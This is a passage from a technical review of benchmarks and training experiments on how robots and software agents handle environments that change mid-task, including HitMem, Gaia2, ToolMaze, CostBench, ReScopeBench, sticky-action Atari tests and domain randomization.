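| ConceptGraphs | Keeps its original memory | 7 of 60 | 11.7% |
| DovSG | Updates its memory of nearby objects before handling something | 11 of 60 | 18.3% |
| DynaMem | Updates continuously and searches everywhere for missing objects | 21 of 60 | 35.0% |
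| HitMem | Updates continuously, trusts old memories less and searches likely places first | 31 of 60 | 51.7% |

The two systems with static memories succeeded only when the object had moved a short distance and was still visible from its old position. DynaMem detected that objects were missing, but its search often used up the remaining steps.

HitMem, which Tang and colleagues designed, gives each remembered object an *activeness* score that falls with time:

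activeness = exp(−λ × time since the robot last saw the object)

For furniture, λ is zero, so the robot's confidence that the table is still there never fades. For small objects such as cups and books, the basic rate is 0.1, which halves their activeness about every seven units of time. When the robot needs a cup, it adds each remembered object's activeness to a measure of how well the object matches the word "cup". A cup it saw recently can therefore rank above a slightly better match it saw long ago.

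If the robot arrives and the cup is gone, it deletes that memory and starts a search:

1. It recalls the path of any person or robot it has seen moving around, and finds the point on that path closest to where the cup used to be.
2. It works out which way the other agent went from there, and considers only the furniture on that side.
3. It ranks this furniture by how likely each piece is to hold a cup, and checks the pieces in order.

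In one run, the robot went to fetch a book and found it gone. The robot had seen part of the other agent's route, so it searched in that direction, checking a sofa before finding the book on an armchair.

Choosing the decay rate involves the same compromise as choosing a memory window in bandit theory. In tests with several rooms, the robot sees each object less often, and a decay rate that worked well in one room could lower the success rate. HitMem therefore uses slower decay in larger homes.

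Jang and colleagues apply a similar idea to different kinds of knowledge. Their system keeps three stores that forget at different rates. The one that forgets fastest holds details of the immediate situation, and the one that forgets slowest holds general rules. The stores lose 30%, 11% and 4% of their content at each step before adding anything new, so after ten steps about 3%, 31% and 66% of the original content remains, leaving aside transfers between stores. Using one forgetting rate for all three lowered the HAZARD fire score from 43.7 to 39.8. But removing either of two unrelated parts of the system raised the score slightly, so small differences in it may not be meaningful.

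With only 60 tasks, HitMem's 51.7% has a margin of error of about 13 points. It clearly beat the static memories, but its 17-point lead over DynaMem is less certain. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a margin of error of about 17 points on that difference. A task-by-task comparison could be more precise, because both systems attempted the same tasks.

Tang and colleagues also tested versions of HitMem with parts removed. The full system completed 31 tasks, the version without decay completed 26, and the version without decay or the guided search completed 19. The drop from 26 to 19 is better evidence that the search helps than the comparison with DynaMem, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

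Dyna-THOR might favour HitMem, since the same researchers designed both. Another agent moves the objects in every task, and HitMem's search uses that agent's path. However, HitMem still completed 28 tasks without any information about the path, relying only on which furniture was likely to hold the object, so the path mattered less than one might expect.

In a further test, Tang and colleagues used 85 household tasks from an older benchmark, ALFRED, and moved the target object while the robot was working. HitMem completed 45 tasks, DynaMem 35 and DovSG 30. Tang and colleagues chose how to disturb the tasks themselves, rather than taking the disturbances from ALFRED.

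Neither test includes runs in which nobody moved anything. Some of HitMem's failures on Dyna-THOR would have happened even if nothing had moved. In one case it failed to recognise a thin plate, and in another it mistook a mug for the cup it needed. Vague instructions lowered its success rate from 51.7% to 28.3%, even though the same objects had moved. If HitMem would complete 60% of the tasks in an undisturbed home, then moving the objects lowered its success rate by about 8 points, but if it would complete 95%, the drop was about 43 points.

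### Events during a task

WorldLeague, from November 2026, provides scores for current models. *Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) tested 13 AI systems on 60 simulated robot tasks. Eight are models that receive camera images and choose commands such as "raise the arm by 8 centimetres". The other five control the robot's movements directly. The simulated clock keeps running while a system decides what to do.

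In WorldShift, a group of 14 tasks, the right action depends on an earlier observation or on something that happens during the task. Eight of the tasks test memory. For example, the robot may have to work out which object in a scene has changed since an earlier observation and deliver that object. The other six test whether the robot can follow rules and recover from disturbances. In one, it has to clear an obstruction from a kitchen work area, deliver an apple, then check the area again and put the obstruction away if it has come back.

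Each task has a list of goals, and the score is the average progress on them, from 0 to 100. Success requires meeting every goal without breaking any of the task's rules. A robot that meets two of four goals scores 50 but doesn't succeed. The table shows the four systems with the highest overall scores. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published scores.

| System | Memory (8 tasks) | Rules and recovery (6 tasks) | WorldShift successes | All 14 WorldShift tasks | Other 46 tasks |
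|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.8 | 16.7 | 4 | 33.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 27.1 | 50.0 | 4 | 36.9 | 17.8 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.1 | 50.0 | 4 | 36.9 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12.5 | 16.7 | 2 | 14.3 | 11.1 |

All four systems scored higher on the WorldShift tasks than on the others. Events during a task presumably don't make it easier, so the other tasks must be harder for different reasons, such as having to fit a cutting board into a narrow slot. The average score on those tasks therefore can't serve as a static baseline for the WorldShift tasks. WorldLeague has no version of the kitchen task in which the obstruction stays away, so its scores can't show how much the obstruction's return hurts performance.

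The differences between models are also uncertain, because each system attempted each task only once. In the rules and recovery group, a single success adds 16.7 points. When Zhou, Li and Wang ran GPT-6.1-Sol again with a different random seed, its memory score rose from 27.1 to 41.7, while its rules and recovery score fell from 50.0 to 33.3.

In one run of a kitchen task, GPT-6-Astra cleared the work area, delivered the apple, noticed that the obstruction had returned and put it away again. GPT-6.1-Sol scored zero on the same task. Five of the memory tasks involved delivering an object that had changed, and the eight models that choose commands made 40 attempts at them in total. The model completed the comparison between the earlier and later scenes in eight attempts, but only one attempt, by Claude Fable 5.2, ended with the right object in the right place.

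Often, the models seem to know what happened but can't complete the physical task. After 12 of the 60 tasks, they answered questions about earlier events or about what had changed. GPT-6-Astra got 83% of these right on average, but its average task score on the same 12 tasks was 26. GPT-6.1-Sol got 81% right and also scored 26. About 29% of GPT-6.1-Sol's movements stopped early, for example because something blocked the way or an arm joint reached its limit. So a model with a low WorldShift score may have noticed the change but failed to pick up the object.

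### Grasping objects that move

The clearest paired test of this kind uses robot arms. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Robotic Manipulation in Dynamic Environments*, built DOMINO, a set of 35 tasks in which the target object moves while the robot reaches for it. A single parameter controls the object's maximum speed, and a value of zero makes the task static.

To create training examples, Fang and colleagues first run a task with a still object and record how long the robot takes. They then work backwards to find where a moving object must start to reach the same place at the right moment. Finally, they repeat the robot's movements while the object moves into position.

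Objects move at a constant velocity at the easiest level, follow curves at the next, and can abruptly change speed or direction at the hardest. The table shows success rates on one task, adjusting a bottle, at the easiest level and at speeds of up to 10 centimetres per second.

| Policy | Trained and tested on still objects | Trained on still, tested on moving | Trained and tested on moving |
|---|---|---|---|
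| ACT | 97% | 37% | 65% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 47% | 16% | 58% |
| π0.5 | 92% | 12% | 52% |

The paired test in the first two columns shows a large effect. ACT and π0.5 performed almost equally well when the bottle was still, but ACT succeeded three times as often as π0.5 when it moved. On another task, pressing an alarm clock, ACT's success rate fell from 29% to 3%.

Fang and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to most such policies using only one camera image at a time. A single image shows where the bottle is but not how fast it is moving. If the bottle moves at 10 centimetres per second and the gripper arrives half a second after the image is taken, it will be 5 centimetres behind the bottle.

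The third column shows that part of the loss came from a lack of suitable training. Training on moving objects raised π0.5's score from 12% to 52%, which is well below its 92% with a still bottle. After this training, OpenVLA-OFT did better with moving bottles than it had with still ones before, so it probably learned more from the new data than how to deal with motion.

DOMINO tests a narrow kind of change. The robot can see the object moving, and at the easiest level the motion is completely regular. The simulator also keeps the object on its path whatever hits it, whereas a real bottle might tip over or roll away. DOMINO measures how much steady, visible motion lowers the robot's performance. A person suddenly taking the bottle may have a different effect.

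Some comparisons between still and moving objects also change the task, so they are not paired tests. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) reports that a standard policy on a real robot arm succeeded in 61% of trials with still objects and 29% with moving ones. But the still tasks were covering a block with a box and putting corn on a rack, while the moving tasks involved picking up a tomato and putting it on a plate. Some of the gap may come from these differences in objects and tasks.

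Fang and colleagues also propose a policy, PUMA, which receives recent motion as input and learns to predict where the object will go. It improved the success rate by 6.3 percentage points over the other policies they tested. A later policy, from *D²-VLA* (2026), combines memory with frequent visual updates and reached 29.3% on DOMINO.

The scores that developers report on their own benchmarks can change a lot when others run the test. *DynamicVLA* (2026) introduced a policy and a benchmark for moving objects, DOM, on which the policy succeeded 47.1% of the time. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Policies to Moving Objects with Kinematic Residuals* (2026) trained that policy further on a less cluttered part of DOM and tested it there, where it succeeded only 25.9% of the time. The original score may still be right, since the training data and test scenes both differed, but the gap shows that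 a success rate with moving objects depends heavily on the choice of scenes, even when the policy starts from the same trained model.

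## Tests of software agents with and without outside events

Paired tests are easier to run in software than in a simulated kitchen. An agent that sends emails or orders cabs doesn't make physical errors such as dropping objects, and a researcher can often switch an outside event on or off while keeping the rest of the task the same. In benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, some models' performance fell very little when a tool failed briefly and returned an error message. Performance fell far more for all of them when a tool returned wrong data without warning, and slow models missed deadlines when the clock kept running while they generated a response.

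### A simulated phone

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on everyday tasks using a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, chat, calendar and cabs. The phone has 101 tools, or commands, such as "send email". Each phone belongs to an invented person and contains between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens of data. The data is mostly consistent across apps, so the people in the contacts app also appear in the messages.

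*ARE* (2025), a paper from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes the platform that runs these phones. The platform treats everything the agent, the user or the outside world does as an event. A designer can schedule an outside event for a fixed time or for a set time after another event, and can also make it wait until several earlier events have happened.

In one example, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother and forward it to the user's father as soon as it arrives. The agent asks for the password in a chat app and looks for the reply there, but the mother sends it by email. The agent has to stop looking in the chat and get the password from the email.

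Whether the agent is notified of that email depends on the platform's notification setting. At the lowest setting, the agent is notified only of messages from the user. The middle setting, which is Gaia2's default, adds emails, chat messages and calendar events, and the highest covers everything. A researcher can lower the setting so that the agent will discover the email only if it checks the inbox.

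The phone's clock keeps running while the model generates its next action. If the model takes a minute, a minute passes on the phone, and a message may arrive in that time. The clock pauses after the agent reports back and resumes when the user replies. If the agent chooses to wait for something, the simulation skips ahead to the next event, so a task that would last hours can finish in minutes.

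The grader checks every action that changes something on the phone against a list prepared by human annotators. Actions that only read information carry no penalty. Details such as ID numbers must match exactly, but a language model judges flexible text such as the body of an email. Actions that depend on each other must come in the right order, and some actions must fall within a time window. On 450 hand-labelled runs, the grader agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone.

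Grading the agent's actions also avoids the problem of the child who moves a mug after the robot has put it away. A later change by someone else doesn't turn a correct run into a failure.

### The cost of thinking

Gaia2 has 800 basic tasks, in five groups of 160. The groups cover long sequences of actions (Execution), finding information (Search), unclear requests (Ambiguity), changes during the task (Adaptability) and deadlines (Time). In one Time task, the agent has to ask several colleagues who is supposed to order a cab, then order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

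Froger and colleagues ran the Time tasks in a normal mode, where the clock runs while the model thinks, and in an "instant" mode, where thinking takes no simulated time. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded. "High" is the setting at which GPT-5 reasons longest.

| Model | Clock runs during thinking | Clock stops during thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.0 | 34.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1 | 26.7 |

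This is the best-controlled paired test in Gaia2 because both columns use the same tasks, tools and scheduled events. The model that scores higher with the clock stopped scores lower than the other model when the clock is running.

GPT-5's results at other reasoning settings fit the same explanation. As reasoning increased from minimal to low to high, its Execution score rose from 31.9 to 52.7 to 69.2, while its Time score fell from 5.2 to 2.3 to 0.0. Wen and colleagues found the same trade-off in games that continue while the agent reasons.

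In the cab task, an agent can miss the deadline because it acts too slowly. Suppose that after the three minutes are up, the agent needs three steps to check for replies, find a cab and order it. At 5 seconds per step, it orders the cab 15 seconds late. At 40 seconds per step, it orders the cab two minutes late and may miss the grader's time window, even though every decision was correct.

The outside events happen in both modes, so this test measures how much slow thinking lowers the score, not how much the events do. GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of the runs with the clock stopped, so slow thinking isn't the only difficulty. Some tasks require several actions at nearly the same time, but the software that connects the model to the phone allows only one action per step. The normal score also depends partly on the company's servers, because the same model could meet more deadlines on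 faster hardware.

Other comparisons within Gaia2 are weaker. GPT-5 (high) scored 69.2 on Execution and 40.4 on Adaptability, but these groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of environmental change.

Another group, Noise, comes closer to a paired test. It reuses 160 of the basic tasks and adds random tool errors, altered tool formats and irrelevant events such as spam. GPT-5 (high) scored 35.4 on these tasks, compared with an average of 48.2 over the five basic groups. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 27.7, compared with 37.6. These results suggest that the additions lower scores by roughly 10 to 13 points, although the 160 reused tasks may be easier or harder than the full set.

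More recently, Yang and colleagues used Gaia2 to evaluate the agents they had trained. The table combines their scores with the original ones.

| Model | Average of five | Time | Adaptability | Execution | Search | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 17.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 48.2 | 0.0 | 40.4 | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 50.5 | 1.2 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 39.4 |
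| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.0 | 2.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 92.8 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4 | 4.4 | 55.0 | 79.4 | 96.2 | 46.9 |

GPT-5's overall score of 42.1 in the original paper is an average over seven groups, including Noise and one in which the agent has to work through other agents. Over the same five groups, GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5, not 14.

GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the Search tasks but scored slightly lower on Time than GPT-4o, a far weaker model that answers without long reasoning. Newer models exist, and a faster one could score much higher on Time without planning any better.

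### Tools that fail

A tool can fail with an error message or return wrong data without one. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark built to compare the two. It has 400 tasks, each requiring a chain of tool calls, such as looking up a share price and converting it to euros. Every task runs once without failures and once under each of four kinds of failure. The table shows success rates in percent for four of the nine models. The GPT-5.5 figures come from Yang and colleagues' more complete listing.

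| Condition | What the faulty tool returns | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | Correct data | 70.0 | 69.8 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Announced, temporary | An error message on the first call only | 67.3 | 68.0 | 60.0 | 49.0 |
| Announced, permanent | An error message on every call | 26.8 | 34.8 | 32.5 | 27.0 |
| Silent, temporary | Wrong data on the first call only | 16.8 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
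| Silent, permanent | Wrong data on every call | 14.0 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Average of the four failures | | 31.2 | 31.1 | 27.3 | 21.9 |

GPT-5.5 lost about 3 points when a tool temporarily returned an error message, and 53 points when it temporarily returned wrong data instead. Calling the tool again would have worked in both cases, so most of the difference must come from the agent failing to notice the problem or to act on it.

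The wrong data was supposed to be obvious. For example, a tool might return a price below zero, a confirmed booking with no booking number, or the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing. All the models received the same faulty responses.

ToolMaze also prevents an agent from avoiding a failure by luck. Many tasks offer more than one tool for the same job, and ToolMaze applies the fault to whichever one the agent calls first. But in a simulator where a person always takes the cup at step 40, a robot that reaches the cup sooner never faces the change.

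Results for permanent failures are harder to interpret. The agent can often switch to another tool, but 100 of the 400 tasks have no alternative, so the agent should stop and tell the user. Under the standard instructions, which are to complete every part of the task and don't mention stopping, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled an announced permanent failure correctly in 9% of these tasks. When Zhu and colleagues warned it that tools might fail and explained when to stop, it succeeded in 60%. Part of the low score therefore came from the instructions, not from an inability to recognise that a task couldn't be completed.

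The warning also helped with temporary failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 49.0% to 75.5% when the failure was announced, almost matching its 77.0% without failures. It could clearly try again, but often didn't without the warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 6.8% to 43.3% on silent temporary failures, still well below its 71.3% without failures.

The warning raised Gemini's average across the four kinds of failure from 26.4% to 46.3%, which moved it from fourth place to first. GLM-5.1's average rose only from 27.3% to 33.8%. A few extra sentences of instructions can therefore change which model appears most robust.

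Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models of different sizes. A tenfold increase in size was associated with about 18 more points on tasks without failures, but only about 5 more points in the rate of recovery from failures. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that doesn't come automatically with size. The evidence for this is weak, because the models come from four developers and differ in much more than size.

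### Whether the rankings really changed

GLM-5.1 led GPT-5.5 by 5.8 points without failures and trailed it by 3.9 points with them. Some of this change could be chance, because the models generate their answers partly at random and a different set of 400 tasks would give somewhat different scores.

A score near 70% on 400 tasks has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. If the two models' results are independent, the difference between their scores has a margin of about 6 points, so GLM-5.1's lead without failures is just within the margin. The average with failures covers 1,600 runs, but these reuse the same 400 tasks. The margin for that difference is about 3 points if a model's results on the same task are unrelated across conditions, and about 5 if they tend to be similar, so GPT-5.5's lead of 3.9 points is also uncertain.

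The gap between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 changed by 9.7 points between the tests without failures and those with them. The margin of error is roughly 7 to 8 points, so GLM-5.1 probably did lose more than GPT-5.5. This change is better supported than the ranking of the two models in either condition. The evidence of a larger loss is stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which led GPT-5.5 by 7.0 points without failures but trailed it by 9.3 with them, falling from first to fifth among the nine models.

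The published results also list two failure-free scores for each model, alongside the two sets of instructions. The two scores differ by 0.8 to 3.5 points, about as much as expected from chance.

### Prices that change during a task

An outside event can leave every tool working but make the agent's plan more expensive than necessary. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests this with travel planning. Some tools carry out a single step, such as searching for restaurants, while others combine several. Each tool has a price, and the agent has to complete the task as cheaply as possible. A program calculates the cheapest sequence of tools and recalculates the remaining steps after every change. The main score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent chose exactly that sequence.

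When nothing changed, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks, so longer plans are difficult even in a static environment.

Liu and colleagues then introduced four kinds of change. The agent gets a message when a tool becomes unavailable or the user's preferences change. It gets no message when prices change or some of the combined tools disappear, although it can see the current tools and prices at each step.

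Price changes lowered scores the most, by about 20 points for GPT-5 and almost 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Losing a tool lowered each model's score by roughly 5 to 10 points. Repeated changes had a larger effect. On seven-step tasks, three price changes lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from about 45% to nearly 10%. Removing combined tools had no consistent effect, probably because it left fewer sequences to compare. A change can make a task easier, as the less slippery ice did in NS-Gym.

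Price changes were harder for the agent than losing a tool, even though they changed the best plan less. On a scale from 0 (the same sequence) to 1 (a completely different one), the best plan changed by an average of 0.38 after a price change and 0.54 after the loss of a tool. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the agent first has to notice a price change. Another possibility is that new prices force the agent to compare all the sequences again, whereas a missing tool only rules some of them out. Repeating the test with the price changes announced would distinguish between these explanations.

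The comparison with the static condition is also imperfectly paired. Tasks of the same length start with the same prices in both conditions, but Liu and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent didn't finish or didn't encounter the planned number of changes. If agents tend to do unusually well or badly in those runs, excluding them biases the measured drop.

Exact matching can also exaggerate the harm. In one of the paper's examples, the cheapest plan costs 83.40 and the agent's costs 84.33, so the agent scores zero on that task for spending about 1% too much. Liu and colleagues don't compare total costs in runs with changes, because a plan that was best before a change may look wasteful afterwards. A 20-point drop could therefore represent a lot of wasted money or very little.

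### Notes that go out of date

In the tests so far, the agent starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. An assistant that works for the same person for months would keep notes on where things are and how the tools work, and those notes could become wrong.

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses ProEvolve to generate successive versions of an online shop and an airline booking service. ProEvolve represents each service as a network in which the points are pieces of information, such as a customer number or an order number, and the links are tools that lead from one piece to another. A new version can add a feature such as payment in instalments, add a shortcut such as a tool that retrieves a customer's purchase history directly, or remove a tool. ProEvolve then updates the data formats and program code to match, and tests whether the new version works.

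The shop has 200 versions with 3,000 tasks, and the airline has 20 versions with 300. Tool names can change between versions, so the grader checks whether the agent obtained the facts it needed, not which tools it used.

Agents that kept memories from earlier versions often made fewer tool calls but completed less of their tasks. Fewer calls would look like greater efficiency in a static test, but after an update they may mean that the agent is relying on an old procedure without checking whether it still works.

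*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReScopeBench and uses it to test newer models. The benchmark has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as cinema booking and course registration. The tasks come in streams of 16 to 32, and each stream contains one to three unannounced changes. For example, a delivery folder may move while the rules for deliveries stay the same, so the agent should correct the location in its notes but keep the rules. Limits on tool use prevent the agent from rediscovering everything for each task.

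Huang and colleagues ran 20 models through every stream twice, once keeping the models' notes and once erasing them after each task. The table shows average scores out of 100 for three of the strongest. The last column gives the percentage of necessary corrections that the model had recorded in its notes by the end of the first task affected by a change.

| Model | Notes erased | Notes kept | First task after a change, notes kept | Corrections recorded |
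|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 |

Keeping notes roughly tripled each model's score. The lower scores just after a change don't directly measure the harm the change did, because the affected tasks differ from the others and every version of the streams includes the changes.

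The runs without notes provide a partial control, because they include the same changes but the agent has no old notes to mislead it. Huang and colleagues calculated how many points the notes added before and after each change. This benefit fell by about 40 points when resources such as seats or time slots changed, and by about 36 when the change affected where information was stored or which tools worked. By the fourth affected task, the benefit had almost fully returned after changes in where information was stored, but was still about 9 points lower after tool changes. These changes happened in different applications, so the type of change may not explain the difference.

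The agents failed to correct outdated information more often than they deleted information that was still right. Huang and colleagues followed 487 cases in which a model's notes had been correct before a change. The notes contained the new information in 21% of cases after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. They kept about 90% of the information that was still valid. Some delay was unavoidable, since a task doesn't always reveal everything that has changed.

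The models also ranked differently on the first task after a change. GPT-6 Astra was second of the 20 models over all tasks with notes and ninth on these first tasks. But each model faced only 26 changes, so chance could easily explain a drop of that size.

ProEvolve and ReScopeBench seem to reach different conclusions about whether memory helps. This may be partly because ReScopeBench has long stretches without changes and makes looking everything up again a lot of work. Old notes save more work when the environment changes rarely and is hard to check. The delivery robot faces the same tradeoff when it decides how many past trips to average.

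### Who chooses the events

Paired software tests give the best causal evidence of how outside events affect agents, because the researcher can repeat a task with one event added or one setting changed. But the size of the effect, and sometimes the ranking of agents, depends on which events the designer includes and how often they happen.

In ToolMaze's failure conditions, nearly every run contains a failure, and the average gives the four kinds equal weight. Suppose instead that a fraction f of an agent's tasks involve a failure, with the same mix of kinds. The expected success rates in percent are then

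GLM-5.1: 75.8 − 48.5f

GPT-5.5: 70.0 − 38.8f

These are equal when f is about 0.59, so GPT-5.5 is the better choice only if failures affect more than about 59% of tasks. If they affect one task in twenty, GLM-5.1 would succeed about 73% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 68%, and the ranking from the static test is correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stays ahead of GPT-5.5 until failures affect about 43% of tasks.

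The mix matters as well. If every failure were announced and permanent, GLM-5.1 would do better than GPT-5.5 at any failure rate.

A success rate also counts all failed tasks equally. An agent that gives up after an error message leaves the user with an unfinished task, but one that accepts a false price may spend the user's money. To reflect this difference, a designer would have to give silent failures, such as accepting a false price, more weight than other failures.

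Scripted events can also be simpler than real ones. In ToolMaze, a temporary failure always ends after one call, whereas a real outage may last for several calls. ToolMaze also uses wrong data designed to be detectable by common sense, but a real service might return yesterday's price, which looks normal. The agent could discover that mistake only by checking another source.

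## Experiments on training with and without change

A test can show that an agent does worse when its environment changes, but finding out whether different training would have helped requires training agents with and without change and comparing them.

### High scores without looking

In the extreme case, nothing unexpected ever happens during training. Many researchers have compared learning algorithms by having them play Atari 2600 games on a platform called the Arcade Learning Environment. The console had no source of randomness, so nearly every game starts in the same state each time, and the same sequence of moves always has the same result. An agent can score well by memorising a good sequence.

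*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2018) describes an algorithm called the Brute that does this. It records the sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues then introduced *sticky actions*. At each step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised sequence calls for a different move at each of ten steps, all ten happen on time in only about 6% of attempts (0.75¹⁰). The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to choose actions from the screen. Each trained for 50 million frames and was scored under the same conditions it trained in.

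| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Adding randomness lowered the Brute's score by at least 60% in every game, but never lowered DQN's by more than about 11%. In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN without randomness and far less than DQN with it.

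Starting each game from a different position would not have solved the problem. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well, because everything after the start remains predictable. They also reproduce Hausknecht and Stone's earlier comparison of two versions of the same agent. The version trained without randomness did better in games without any, but the version trained with some coped better with disturbances.

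Simulated walking has a similar weakness. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested a controller that receives no information from sensors. It moves each joint along a repeating wave:

target position = amplitude · sin(phase + shift) + offset

An optimiser tunes about a dozen numbers, such as the amplitudes and shifts, and the controller then repeats the same motion whatever happens. Across five standard simulated tasks, the controller performed about as well as PPO, whose policies have about 800 times as many parameters, but worse than SAC, the best algorithm tested.

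Raffin and colleagues then disturbed the simulation. Noise or a fault in one sensor quickly lowered SAC's performance, even though it didn't need that sensor. A version of SAC trained with noise on the sensor learned to ignore it. Sensor faults didn't affect the open-loop controller, but random pushes lowered its score because it couldn't respond to them.

SAC's average speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on a real four-legged robot, while the open-loop controller's fell from 0.55 to 0.36. Nothing in the robot's surroundings had changed. The simulator didn't model the motors' dynamics, and SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked there but not on the real robot.

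These experiments concern missing randomness rather than changing rules. The probability of a sticky action stays at 25% throughout, so the environment is stationary. Space Invaders is already dynamic, since the aliens advance even when the player does nothing. But they respond identically to identical play, so an agent can succeed without learning to react to them.

### Varying the physics between episodes

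Robotics researchers often use domain randomization to prepare a policy for conditions that the simulator gets wrong. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used it to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target:

1. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new physical properties at random, such as the mass of each part of the arm and the friction of the puck. There are 95 randomized parameters in all.
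2. Most of these properties then stay the same until the episode ends. Sensor noise and the time between actions vary at every step.
3. The policy receives no information about the properties. A policy with a memory can work them out from how the arm and the puck respond.
4. Training adjusts the policy to do well on average over all the draws.

Peng and colleagues trained the same kind of memoryless network with and without randomization, then tested both on a real robot arm. The network trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and the one trained without it failed in all 10. If the two were equally good, a gap that large in favour of randomization would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A policy with a memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials.

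The policy also succeeded 91% of the time with a packet of crisps attached to the bottom of the real puck, which changed how the puck slid. But the packet was there from the start of each trial, so the policy never had to detect a change partway through.

Without randomized timing, the success rate of the policy with a memory fell from 89% to 29%, and without sensor noise it fell to 25%. Peng and colleagues explain that the real arm has delays and noisy sensors, so a policy needs to be trained with both. This is a simpler explanation than the value of change within an episode, which the results might seem to show because timing and noise were the two things that varied at every step.

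This kind of randomization therefore mostly prepares an agent for change between episodes. Khetarpal and colleagues make a related point about meta-learning, in which an agent practises learning new tasks. They argue that a sequence of tasks isn't really non-stationary if all the tasks come from one fixed distribution.

### Inferring conditions while walking

A policy that has to work under every condition may become too cautious in most of them. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, instead trained a four-legged robot to estimate its current conditions and adjust its walk. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, works as follows:

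1. In the simulator, a walking policy trains with access to the true conditions, including friction, load, motor strength and the height of the ground. A small network compresses these 17 numbers into 8 that summarise how the robot should adjust.
2. A second network learns to estimate those 8 numbers from the robot's movements and commands over the last half second. This works because the same command moves a leg differently on ice than on carpet. The simulator knows the right answer, so it can correct each estimate.
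3. During this second stage, the robot walks using the network's own estimates, which are poor at first. The network therefore also learns from stumbles.
4. On the real robot, the second network updates its estimate 10 times a second, and the walking policy chooses movements 100 times a second.

Unlike Peng and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues also changed the physics during episodes, without notice. The chance of a change at each step was 0.4% in training and 1% in testing, or about 4 changes in a full 1,000-step training episode and 10 in a test episode of the same length. The table shows how often the simulated robot succeeded.

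| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Receives the true conditions | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Randomization alone | 62.4% |
| Rapid motor adaptation with the estimates switched off | 52.1% |

The estimates closed about 80% of the gap between randomization alone and full knowledge of the conditions. In a test on a real oily surface, the estimate shifted when the robot began to slip, and the robot crossed it in 90% of runs.

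This comparison shows the value of inferring the conditions, but not the value of training with changes during episodes. To measure the effect of those changes, Kumar and colleagues would have needed a second robot trained the same way, but with physics that stayed constant within each episode.

The real robot also doesn't keep learning. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that only the estimate changes as the robot walks, while the parameters of both networks stay fixed after training.

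Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, compared five approaches on a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kilograms. They tested each in a second simulator, once with a 15-kilogram load and once on a slippery floor.

| Training | Success with heavy load | Success on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range of physics, covering neither test | 3.3% | 53.7% |
| Wide range, covering both tests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
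| Wide range plus rapid motor adaptation | 70.0% | 94.7% |
| Simulator adjusted to match measured load and friction | 96.0% | 0.0% |
| Learned simulator | 97.3% | 98.7% |

Training on a wide range of conditions produced a robot that shuffled on its knees. This kept it stable in every condition, but Dai and colleagues counted it as a failure because the task was to walk upright. Training on more variation therefore isn't always better, even when it includes the test conditions. A policy that could infer its conditions did far better when trained on the same range.

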